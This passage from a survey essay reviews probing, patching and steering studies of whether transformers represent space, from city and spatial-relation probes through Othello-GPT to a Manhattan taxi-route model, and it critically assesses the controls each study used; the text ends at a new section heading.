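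Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, show how easily an edit can push activations outside their normal range. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. When they moved an activation from one day to another in a straight line across the loop, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they followed the loop, the probability moved through the days in order. Damage from an edit that leaves the normal range is therefore poor evidence about what the edited direction represents.

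Targeted edits are more informative than damage. Chen and colleagues pushed Tokyo's activation until the probe decoded it as Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. They read such shifts as evidence of a world model of space. But a network with nothing except country labels would behave in the same way. Suppose it has one direction for each of four countries, and that a longitude probe has learned to weight each by the country's approximate longitude. Tokyo starts with a value of 1 for Japan and 0 for the others. The smallest edit that moves its decoded longitude from 138 to −58, that of Buenos Aires, gives these values:

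| Country label | Probe weight | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 138 | 1 | 0.36 |
| South Korea | 128 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Argentina | −64 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brazil | −50 | 0 | 0.23 |

The South American labels rise, the Asian ones fall and Japan stays highest, as in the experiment. The geographical pattern comes from the probe's weights, and the edit writes it into the activations. The experiments therefore suggest that the network's predictions depend on something correlated with location, but not that it has a map. To test for a map, researchers could shift a city's encoded location a short distance within its own country and ask the model which of two towns is now nearer, since country labels alone could not determine the answer.

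### Left, right, above and below

Positions can also come from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct short sentences that place one household object relative to another, such as a cup above a table. They used 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers tested. This is unsurprising because the sentence states the relation, so the probe only has to distinguish six phrases.

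Their tests of geometry are stricter. In real space, left is the reverse of right, and both are at right angles to above. Tehenan and colleagues reversed the probe direction for each relation and calculated its cosine with the direction for the opposite relation, which is 1 if the two original directions are exactly opposed. They did this with the full activations and again after reducing the probe directions to the three dimensions in which they varied most. The table gives the results for layer 24 and the success of the steering experiment described below.

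| Pair | Cosine, full activations | Cosine, three dimensions | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| above / below | 0.447 | 0.978 | 100% / 100% |
| left / right | 0.964 | 0.997 | 100% / 79% |
| in front / behind | 0.113 | 0.995 | 62% / 5% |

In the full activations, only "left" and "right" are nearly opposite. Six unrelated, equally distinct categories, such as six kinds of fruit, would score 0.2 against one another, because a probe direction points roughly from the average of the other categories towards its own. The score for "in front" and "behind" is lower than this.

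The reduction to three dimensions makes the opposition look much stronger than it is. Two directions that are more than 90 degrees apart vary more along the line joining them than along the line midway between them. If the reduction keeps only the joining line, they appear as exact opposites, even if they were originally only 96 degrees apart, as "in front" and "behind" were.

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors for spatial relations add up, for example whether the vector for "diagonally above and to the right" is the sum of those for "above" and "right". The average cosine was 0.40 in the full activations and 0.99 after a similar reduction. Again, the result may have a simpler explanation, because the diagonal phrase contains both "above" and "right".

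In their steering experiment, Tehenan and colleagues added a direction to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The model gave the steered relation in 74.3% of 600 trials. They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation, but they report no comparison with random directions. Steering so close to the answer may also only make a particular word more likely. If the edit had changed the object's position in the model's representation, related answers should have changed too. For example, a model steered to place the cup to the left of the table should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup.

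The failure with "behind" also counts against a shared axis, because on such an axis moving an object behind another would be the reverse of moving it in front. "Behind" did far worse than "in front of" even though it is a single word, which counts against Tehenan and colleagues' suggestion that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens.

Even perfect scores on such tests would show little about whether a model represents a space. Four labels in two opposed pairs form a cross even when they aren't spatial, as "hot", "cold", "rich" and "poor" would. The labels don't specify distance, which Tehenan and colleagues explicitly leave out. Showing that a model places objects in a common space would require several objects in one scene. If a lamp is left of a cup and the cup is left of a book, the model should place the lamp further from the book than it places the cup,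 and moving the cup should change its relation to both other objects.

### Layouts that the model has to work out

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used questions whose answers do not appear in the prompt. One type gives a chain of facts, such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A", and asks how the objects at its two ends are related. Another gives a starting direction and a series of turns. A third starts at the origin of a coordinate system and lists operations, such as moving three units forward or reflecting the position across an axis. The model answered these four-option questions with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

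These are the English results for the two instruction-tuned models, with R² from the best layer:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B R² | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of relations | 49.0% | 0.37 | 4.0% | 0.38 |
| Turns | 28.0% | −0.01 | 2.0% | −0.01 |
| Spatial operations | 62.0% | 0.40 | 2.0% | 0.39 |

(For Qwen and the spatial operations, the paper's text instead gives an R² of about 0.25.) An R² of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so these codes are much less precise than the maps of real places. Llama's activations held as much spatial information as Qwen's, but this did not lead to correct answers. Llama scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it seldom produced an option letter at all.

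To test whether the model uses spatial codes, An and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed in one operation, such as a move to the left instead of right. When they copied the activations at one layer from one run into the other, the output shifted towards the answer to the prompt the activations came from. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal at the final layers. This shows where the difference between the prompts still affects the output, but the copied activations could contain the instruction itself, or a partly completed calculation, instead of a position.

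For the ablations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They estimated how much each feature affected the answer, then removed those with the largest estimated effects. Accuracy fell by 29% on turns and by 14.5% on spatial operations, whereas removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. But removing features chosen for their influence on the answer is bound to lower accuracy more than removing others, so the non-spatial features used as controls should have had a similar estimated influence.

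The result for turns is also hard to interpret as a loss of spatial ability. No model scored above 28% on that task, so the 29% drop cannot be in percentage points. A relative drop of 29% would take Qwen from 28% to about 20%, which is worse than guessing. The model had hardly any ability to lose, and probes found no trace of the direction it was supposed to track. Removing the features may instead have affected how the model chose among the option letters.

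An and colleagues describe the spatial codes as fragmented, and as transient because the probe scores fall sharply in the last layers. The model may still use the codes, since its final output is a letter and it no longer needs the coordinates once it has selected "B". The small effect of patching at the final layers may have a similar explanation. Copying the entire last-token activation after the final layer would reproduce the other run's answer exactly, so the small effect suggests that the copy left out at least part of that activation. By then, the relevant information may have moved to the part that wasn't copied.

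They call the codes fragmented because the three tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their features, less than one would expect if a common map served all three. But they trained the autoencoders at each task's own best layer, and the features depend on the training run as well as on the model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that different runs can divide the same curved structure in different ways. The low overlap is therefore only weak evidence against a shared code. On turns, Qwen did little better than guessing and the probe scores were near zero, which is better evidence that these models have no general-purpose spatial model.

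### Geometric relations that do not reach the output

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) found a much clearer gap between what a probe can read and what a model reports. Eight models were given text versions of engineering sketches, which list lines, circles and other elements with their numerical parameters. The task was to name the relation between two elements: parallel, perpendicular, tangent, one of four others, or none. For each relation, the macro-F1 score combines the share of cases a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that relation, then averages the results with equal weight. A perfect classifier scores 1 and uniform guessing scores about 0.125.

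Linear probes scored between 0.68 and 0.72. A conventional machine-learning method did about as well from the raw numbers, so the relations were already implicit in the input. Even networks of the same design with random weights gave scores of 0.48 to 0.55. Training made the relations easier for a linear probe to read.

When Liang and colleagues had the models state the relation for each pair directly, by completing a line of the form "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =", the models scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B gave the same relation for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels raised the scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

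They then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel", using the difference between the average activations for the two classes. At the greatest strength, this produced the intended answer in 0% to 7.0% of cases, no better than random directions of the same length, which produced it in 0.5% to 8.2%. Tehenan and colleagues did not include this random-direction control.

The failure is limited evidence. The edits may have been too small, since their lengths were fixed at up to 8 units regardless of the distance between the two averages. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the model might use several context-dependent features instead of one direction shared by all examples. The curvature that Wurgaft and colleagues describe is a less likely cause, because a straight path and a curved one end at the same point. Curvature better explains strange outputs partway along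 the path than a failure at its end.

Liang and colleagues also tried patching: they added noise to one element's input, which changed the probe's prediction, then restored that element's clean activation at a later layer. At layer 4, this brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. But they scored the result with the probe rather than the model's answer, so it shows that information flows to where the probe reads it. Like the classifier result in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, it does not show that the model's output depends on that information.

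Fine-tuning on only 400 labelled pairs narrowed the gap, raising the three models' scores to between 0.64 and 0.70 on the question they had previously failed. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.61 to 0.63, and the conventional method scored at most 0.48. The original activations therefore contained information that was useful for the task but hardly affected the answers. Fine-tuning may have connected this information to the output, or it may have changed the representation as well. The original models might still use the information to continue a sketch plausibly, without having learned to label the sketch correctly.

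### Position within a line of text

The strongest evidence that a language model uses a code for position concerns position within the text itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's publicly released model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Many documents have a fixed line width, so predicting their text includes predicting the line breaks. Because the model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

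The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe recovered the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for the different counts form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, so the model does not store the count along a single direction.

Removing these dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The researchers compared this with removing a random set of dimensions, which is a lenient control for the reason given above. The specific effect on line breaks is better evidence, because a general disruption would have harmed other predictions too.

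They also changed the count without destroying it. In a passage whose last line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for the actual count and added the average for another:

h′ = h − μ(actual count) + μ(new count).

They made the change at the last two tokens and kept the two counts consistent. Editing only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Unlike the damage in GPT-Neo, this change is specific and follows from what the code is supposed to represent.

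Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the network use the curve. Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to compare it with the curve for the line width. A simplified version with circles shows why this works. If each character corresponds to an angle θ, the match between the two vectors after rotation is

match = cos[θ × (width − count − offset)],

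where the offset is the number of characters by which the head rotates the curve. The match is greatest when the number of characters left equals the offset. On a 50-character line with 42 used, a head with an offset of 8 responds most strongly. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space, and the network compares it with the length of the next word. Here the geometry does part of the computation, which none of the studies of cities has shown.

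The finding may not apply to geography. A line of text has one dimension, and the model can derive the count from its input at every token. Training also directly rewards correct line breaks, whereas few sentences require knowing the distance between two cities. In addition, the finding comes from one proprietary model, studied by the company that built it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks.

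Wurgaft and colleagues found a related link between the geometry of activations and the output of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They compared how much the model's probabilities changed from one answer to another with the distance between the corresponding activations. For days of the week, the correlation was 0.99 when they measured distance along the curve formed by the activations and 0.89 when they measured it in a straight line. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. The activations came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where a strong link is less surprising than in the middle of the network.

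### Colour

Bhalla and colleagues ran the closest thing to an intervention on a colour space in a text-only model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hex codes and found that the activations at layer 19 lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. When they moved an activation gradually from one colour's average to another's, the model's predicted colour names changed smoothly.

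This suggests that the model uses the surface to turn hex codes into names. But the code already contains the colour's coordinates, so the experiment does not test what the model learned from ordinary text about how colours look. The same limitation applies to the hue circle that Singh and Chopra found. There seems to be no equivalent test for colour words. One could shift the activation for "crimson" a little towards orange and check whether the model changes its answers about which colours are similar or only says "orange" more often.

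*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) controls well for that last problem in an experiment on Chameleon, a model that takes both images and text. The experiment shows the model two colours in one image and uses vectors for colour words to replace the activations for only one of them. A trial counts as a success only if the model names the new colour and still names the other one correctly. An edit that merely made the new colour's name more likely would tend to make the model misname the other colour.

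Steering colour does not always work, even in models that take images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on pictures of colour words written in coloured ink. Steering the ink colour succeeded in only 36.67% of cases, with almost no average shift towards the new colour. Steering the written word and the ink colour together succeeded every time.

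## Transformers trained on a known board or street map

The edits to city activations could not show whether the model had a map or only a set of country labels. Researchers can run a stricter test by training a transformer from scratch on a small artificial world. They choose the rules and generate the data, so they know the true state of the world after every token and can compute which outputs are correct. The tokens are arbitrary labels that lack the clues found in the spelling of place names, and the network is trained on no other data.

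### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicates that C5 is next to D5, that discs have colours or that there is a board.

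One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the first network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained a copy on data with no games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

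They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the problem was the labels, because the network, which predicts moves for both sides, records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares.

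Simple arithmetic explains the earlier failure. Let s be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for an empty square, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = s × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of s and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them. It can still recognise empty squares. Over a whole game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours would be right about 73% of the time. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, the linear probe for colour was right 75% of the time.

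### One edit, step by step

Suppose that Black opens with C5, where letters label the rows and numbers the columns. This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. The centre of the board is then:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | | |
| C | | | black | |
| D | | black | black | |
| E | | white | black | |
| F | | | | |

White can play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc against the white disc on E4.

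To make the network treat D5 as white, Nanda and colleagues' method adds the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at successive layers:

h′ = h + α d(D5, mine),

where α sets the strength. If the network works out legal moves from this code, its predictions should now fit the edited board. C6 should become unlikely, because D5 no longer holds a black disc to trap. B5, D3 and F5 should become likely, because each now traps a black disc against D5. C4 and E6 should stay as they were. No legal game leads to this position, so the network cannot have memorised the answer.

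The researchers score an edit by taking as many top predictions as there are legal moves on the edited board, here five, and counting the moves wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues found an average of 0.10 errors after the edit, compared with 2.72 when predictions made without the edit were scored against the altered board. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated edit based on their nonlinear probe. Their edit averaged 0.06 errors on positions that no legal game can reach, compared with 2.59 without it.

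When the researcher changes the network's internal representation of one square, the probabilities of moves to other squares change as the rules require. Making the edited square's name more likely could not have this effect. That square, D5, is one of the four starting squares, so its name is not in the network's vocabulary. This experiment is much better evidence that the network uses its representation of the board than the experiments on cities are for their representations.

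When Li and colleagues made the change at only one layer, the next layer restored the true disc, so they had to repeat the change at each later layer.

Representing what is on each square is different from representing where the squares are. Li and colleagues plotted the probe directions for all 64 squares and found that those for neighbouring squares formed a bent grid, clearer than the jumbled one from an untrained network. They suggest that the shape may come from correlations between the states of neighbouring squares. This is similar to the explanation that geographical maps come from word statistics. The edits do not test whether the network uses the grid.

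### Many local rules

The network, known as Othello-GPT, probably computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) reports evidence for this. For example, one rule might be that if C5 has just been played, D5 was the opponent's and E5 is the player's own, then D5 becomes the player's. A programmer would instead use a single procedure that starts at the square just played, looks along each of the eight directions and flips any trapped discs. jylin04 cannot rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure, but thinks it probably has only the local rules.

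Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network does not always follow the same procedure. If it first worked out the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the full board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes decodable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves when few empty squares are left. Yet edits to the board code in the second half of the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use the board code alongside some shortcuts.

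The objection counts more against the claim that the network discovered the rules of Othello in compact form than against the claim that it represents the board, since many local rules can together produce an accurate board that later layers use. A transformer may also gain little from a more compact procedure. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot update the board one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* adds that reusing one general rule at every square may not be more efficient for this architecture than storing the conditions for each square separately. On this view, local rules may be close to the best the network can do.

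*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no general advantage, and many models did worse with it.

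Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in one respect, because high similarity cannot show that the models had learned the board accurately. These models had trained on only 20,000 games, and more than a quarter of their predictions on random games were still illegal. Final-layer activations also determine the next move, so models that predict similar moves should have similar activations there, whatever they compute in earlier layers.

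*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the same controlled approach to transformers with multiple world models. A street network poses a different challenge because the model must track its position and find a route to a distant place.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers could recover Manhattan's streets from directions alone. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between intersections once per direction of travel. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", then an end-of-ride token. The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

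All three models passed the usual checks. Their next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal turns is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is full, so if the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

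They therefore test longer sequences. They treat the city as a finite automaton, a list of states with a rule for where each move leads from each state. A state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. Two routes that lead to the same state should have exactly the same legal continuations. If the routes lead to different states, at least one continuation should be legal after only one of them, though the difference may appear only after many moves.

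The compression test takes two routes of the same length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes routes to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that separate them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that the model makes.

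In the detour test, the researchers replace some of the model's turns with other legal ones, making sure the taxi can still reach its destination in time. The last two columns below give the share of valid routes when each turn has a 10% or 75% chance of being replaced at random.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision / recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
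| Shortest, with noise | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

When 75% of turns were replaced with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the random-walk model's share of valid routes fell to 51%. The other two models were far more fragile. Replacing just 1% of turns at random reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

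Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and followed the model's directions between them. They drew the real street when a move was legal, and otherwise added a street in that direction to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection that let them follow the rest of the route for longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need bridges to pass over their neighbours. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

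A model can score poorly on the compression test while making few errors, because a pair of routes fails if the model rejects a single token in any of the 30 continuations. If only 2.3% of continuations failed on average, independently of one another, the model would pass about half of the pairs (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the model confuses half of all states. The collapse of the shortest-route models under light detours is harder to dismiss.

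Li and colleagues' two Othello networks showed a similar contrast on the same tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and still played almost perfectly after detours. The championship network scored 0.00, and when one move in ten was replaced at random, only 5% of its games stayed legal. In both worlds, models trained on random data learned more of the structure than those trained on purposeful data, though the random datasets were also much larger.

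### What the random-walk model represents

A model may produce an impossible turn because its map is wrong or because it tracks its location incorrectly, and its routes alone do not show which. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. They argue that the model has an accurate map and goes wrong mainly when it loses track of its location.

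For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over rides passing through it, c(v), and subtracted the average over all intersections:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄.

At layer 18, they decoded the taxi's location by finding the nearest of these averages. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time on new rides.

They tested for use by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose that the destination is one move north of intersection T and one move east of intersection X. With the taxi at X, the researchers subtract the direction for X from the activation at layer 11 and add the direction for T:

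h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X).

If the model uses the code, it should now choose north. In 200 such cases, it chose the correct move for T 93% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections. This is a fairer control than arbitrary directions, because the model uses the directions of other intersections.

A map must also contain the connections between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues put the vector direction for an intersection into an otherwise neutral input, gave the model a legal move and measured which intersection's vector direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. They also fitted a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. These probes were right 89.2% of the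 time at intersections left out of the fitting.

Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probe because the steering test gave erratic results. As a smaller model was trained, its top-five score on the steering test fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, although the probe's accuracy rose. But as in the studies of places, if the activations contain accurate locations, the probe might learn the typical step to the north or east, and so supply the connection that the model was supposed to represent. The steering test requires the model to produce the next intersection, so a high score on it is better evidence that the model represents the street.

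A linear probe fitted to 80% of the intersections also predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest, with an R² of 0.988. In an untrained network of the same design, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. Random weights apparently preserve much of the geography in the input, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections have similar origins and destinations. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses the coordinates the probe decodes.

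### Keeping track and heading for the goal

The model updates its location codes from earlier in the ride rather than recalculating its location from the full list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues removed these past codes on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the codes from the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7%. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no effect.

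The location code determines which moves are legal. To select the legal move that leads to the destination, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction from the taxi to its destination and averaged the activations in each group. The averages define a plane in which the angle of an activation gives the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

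Setting this angle by hand made the taxi travel in the chosen direction, again with a median error of about 18 degrees over 12 moves. When the researchers removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane left that share at 94%.

The compass is the best evidence here that a transformer uses spatial geometry to act. A model can make legal turns using only a list of the exits at each intersection, but the direction to the goal depends on the relative position of two intersections that may be far apart. There are about 21 million possible pairs, so the model probably computes the direction from some representation of the two locations, though the experiments do not show how.

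### Overlapping codes

The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, and it mostly uses far fewer, since 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation between intersections. Thousands of directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in so small a space, so they overlap, which is called superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees (a cosine of 0.67).

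Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. Suppose the model writes the true intersection A with strength w, and the direction for B has a cosine of 0.67 with that for A. Reading the activation along each direction gives

reading for A = w + noise along A,
reading for B = 0.67w + noise along B.

B looks more likely than A if the noise adds over 0.33w more to B than to A, where w is the strength of the signal. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals to a strength of 509, at which this takes a difference of about 170. The median strength in the worst group of failures was 171, at which a difference of about 56 is enough. The noise along a single direction was typically between 50 and 90.

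Many such mistakes do no immediate harm, because the nearest directions tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves, even if they are far apart in the city. There are 104 sets of legal moves, and 91% of intersections have a direction that is closest to the average for their own set. If the model confuses two crossroads where every turn is allowed, its next move will still be legal, and the codes from earlier in the ride can then help it recover its true location. Beckmann and colleagues call this grouping by legal moves affordance packing, after the psychological term for the actions that a situation allows.

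Vafa and other colleagues had also found in 2025 that sequence models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, but were more critical of this tendency. A model that recognised only such groups would have no map, since it could not tell which intersection comes next. In the random-walk model, the groups coexist with a code for individual intersections and seem to form before it. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training. At 3,000 steps, it had the complete set of legal moves right for 98% of intersections, but they could reliably decode only 22% of them. By the end of training, they could reliably decode 99.6%.

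### Why the reconstructed map looked incoherent

The random-walk model was trained on wandering rides that usually ended close to where they began. The shortest route from origin to destination had a median length of 9 moves. For the reconstruction, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs with a median distance of 32 moves. Because the model had learned to wander, many of these rides were still far from their destination after 60 moves. Such cases made up only 0.1% of the training distribution, and the location signal weakened sharply in them.

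About 8.5% of the rides contained an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues sorted these failures by the state of the location code just before the move. They then removed the noise from the code and measured how much this reduced the probability of illegal moves.

| State of the location code | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A related but wrong intersection is most active | 25% | 80% |
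| The right intersection is most active, but others interfere | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop is active, with high noise | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% were unlucky draws of moves to which the model had given almost no probability.

These results weaken the argument that the tangled map shows an incoherent representation of the streets. The reconstruction adds a false street when the model makes an illegal move, even if the model's only error was in tracking its location. Random errors in correct routes are a poor comparison, because a model that tracks its location incorrectly may then make several moves that would be right at a different intersection.

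The compression score depends heavily on the distance to the goal. Beckmann and colleagues kept the same pairs of routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the goal was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. In nearly every case, the correct shared intersection could still be decoded from both routes, so the model had encoded that they led to the same place and its errors arose later.

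Vafa and colleagues defined success more strictly, however. They required a model to accept exactly the sequences, of any length, that the real city allows. A model that makes mistakes on long rides fails that requirement, whatever its activations contain, and would also be a poor navigation system. The two papers therefore differ less on how well the model performs than on what its failures show.

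The repair experiments leave some doubt about the cause. To clear the noise, the researchers removed everything in the location code except the part along the true intersection's direction. This requires knowing where the taxi is, so the edit gives the later layers the correct location. It shows that they can use it, but the same edit might also fix errors with other causes. A further experiment supports the proposed cause more directly. When the researchers strengthened a wrong intersection's direction on rides that had been going well, the model made illegal moves in up to 48% of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection.

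Correcting the model after every move, by adding the direction that represents the true intersection, raised the share of rides with no illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the detour test, which was 63.1% in Beckmann and colleagues' run, rose only to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the model has other weaknesses or the correction was too small to overcome the noise.

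The paper is also a preprint, and most of its detailed evidence comes from one network. Two smaller models trained on random walks gave similar results, but the models trained on shortest routes did not. By the same measure that gave 99.6%, only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections were reliably decodable, and probes found few of their streets. The averaging method may understate what these models represent, since a trained probe did much better on one of them. But Beckmann and colleagues' defence covers only the model that did best in the original tests. The two models that were good at finding short routes but failed after a few detours may not have a usable map.

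### From small worlds to ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the random-walk model show that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn a world that its input never describes, and use what it has learned. Anyone who argues that prediction can produce only surface correlations has to explain why editing Othello-GPT's representation of one square changes which nearby moves it predicts as legal.

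Ordinary text may not have the same effect. The random-walk model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens about 9,846 streets, nearly half a million per street, and the current location in the walk always determined which tokens could come next. A small town's name may appear only a few times in a language model's training data, usually in sentences that do not depend on exactly where the town is. People also write selectively, for a purpose, and models trained on similarly selective data, such as champions' games and short driving routes, learned less of the underlying structure.

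Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on eight ordinary language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, using puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the arrangement. But when it received two sets of statements with the same implications, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases. The test is strict, because disagreement on any one of five possible further statements counts as a failure. If the disagreements were independent, a score of 21% would mean agreement on about 73% of the statements. GPT-4 was still strikingly inconsistent for a model that had solved all the complete puzzles, but the result does not show whether it lacked a representation of the seating or failed to use one reliably.

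This would be harder to check inside a large model than inside the taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues found the code for each intersection by averaging activations labelled with the taxi's true location. They also knew every legal move, so they could check each failure against the right answer. For a described room or a real city, researchers can supply some of these labels, but they have no complete list of the states that the text could put the model in. The taxi model still gives reason for caution in judging language models by their answers, because its worst routes seemed to come from a false map but were usually caused by a faulty location code.

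## What models do with direction and colour words when prompted

When a language model answers questions about words such as "north" and "blue", it may only be repeating what it memorised from the web. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a test that controls for this. They gave text-only models examples of what a few direction or colour words refer to, then checked whether the models could apply other words not in the examples.

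### Naming unseen directions and colours

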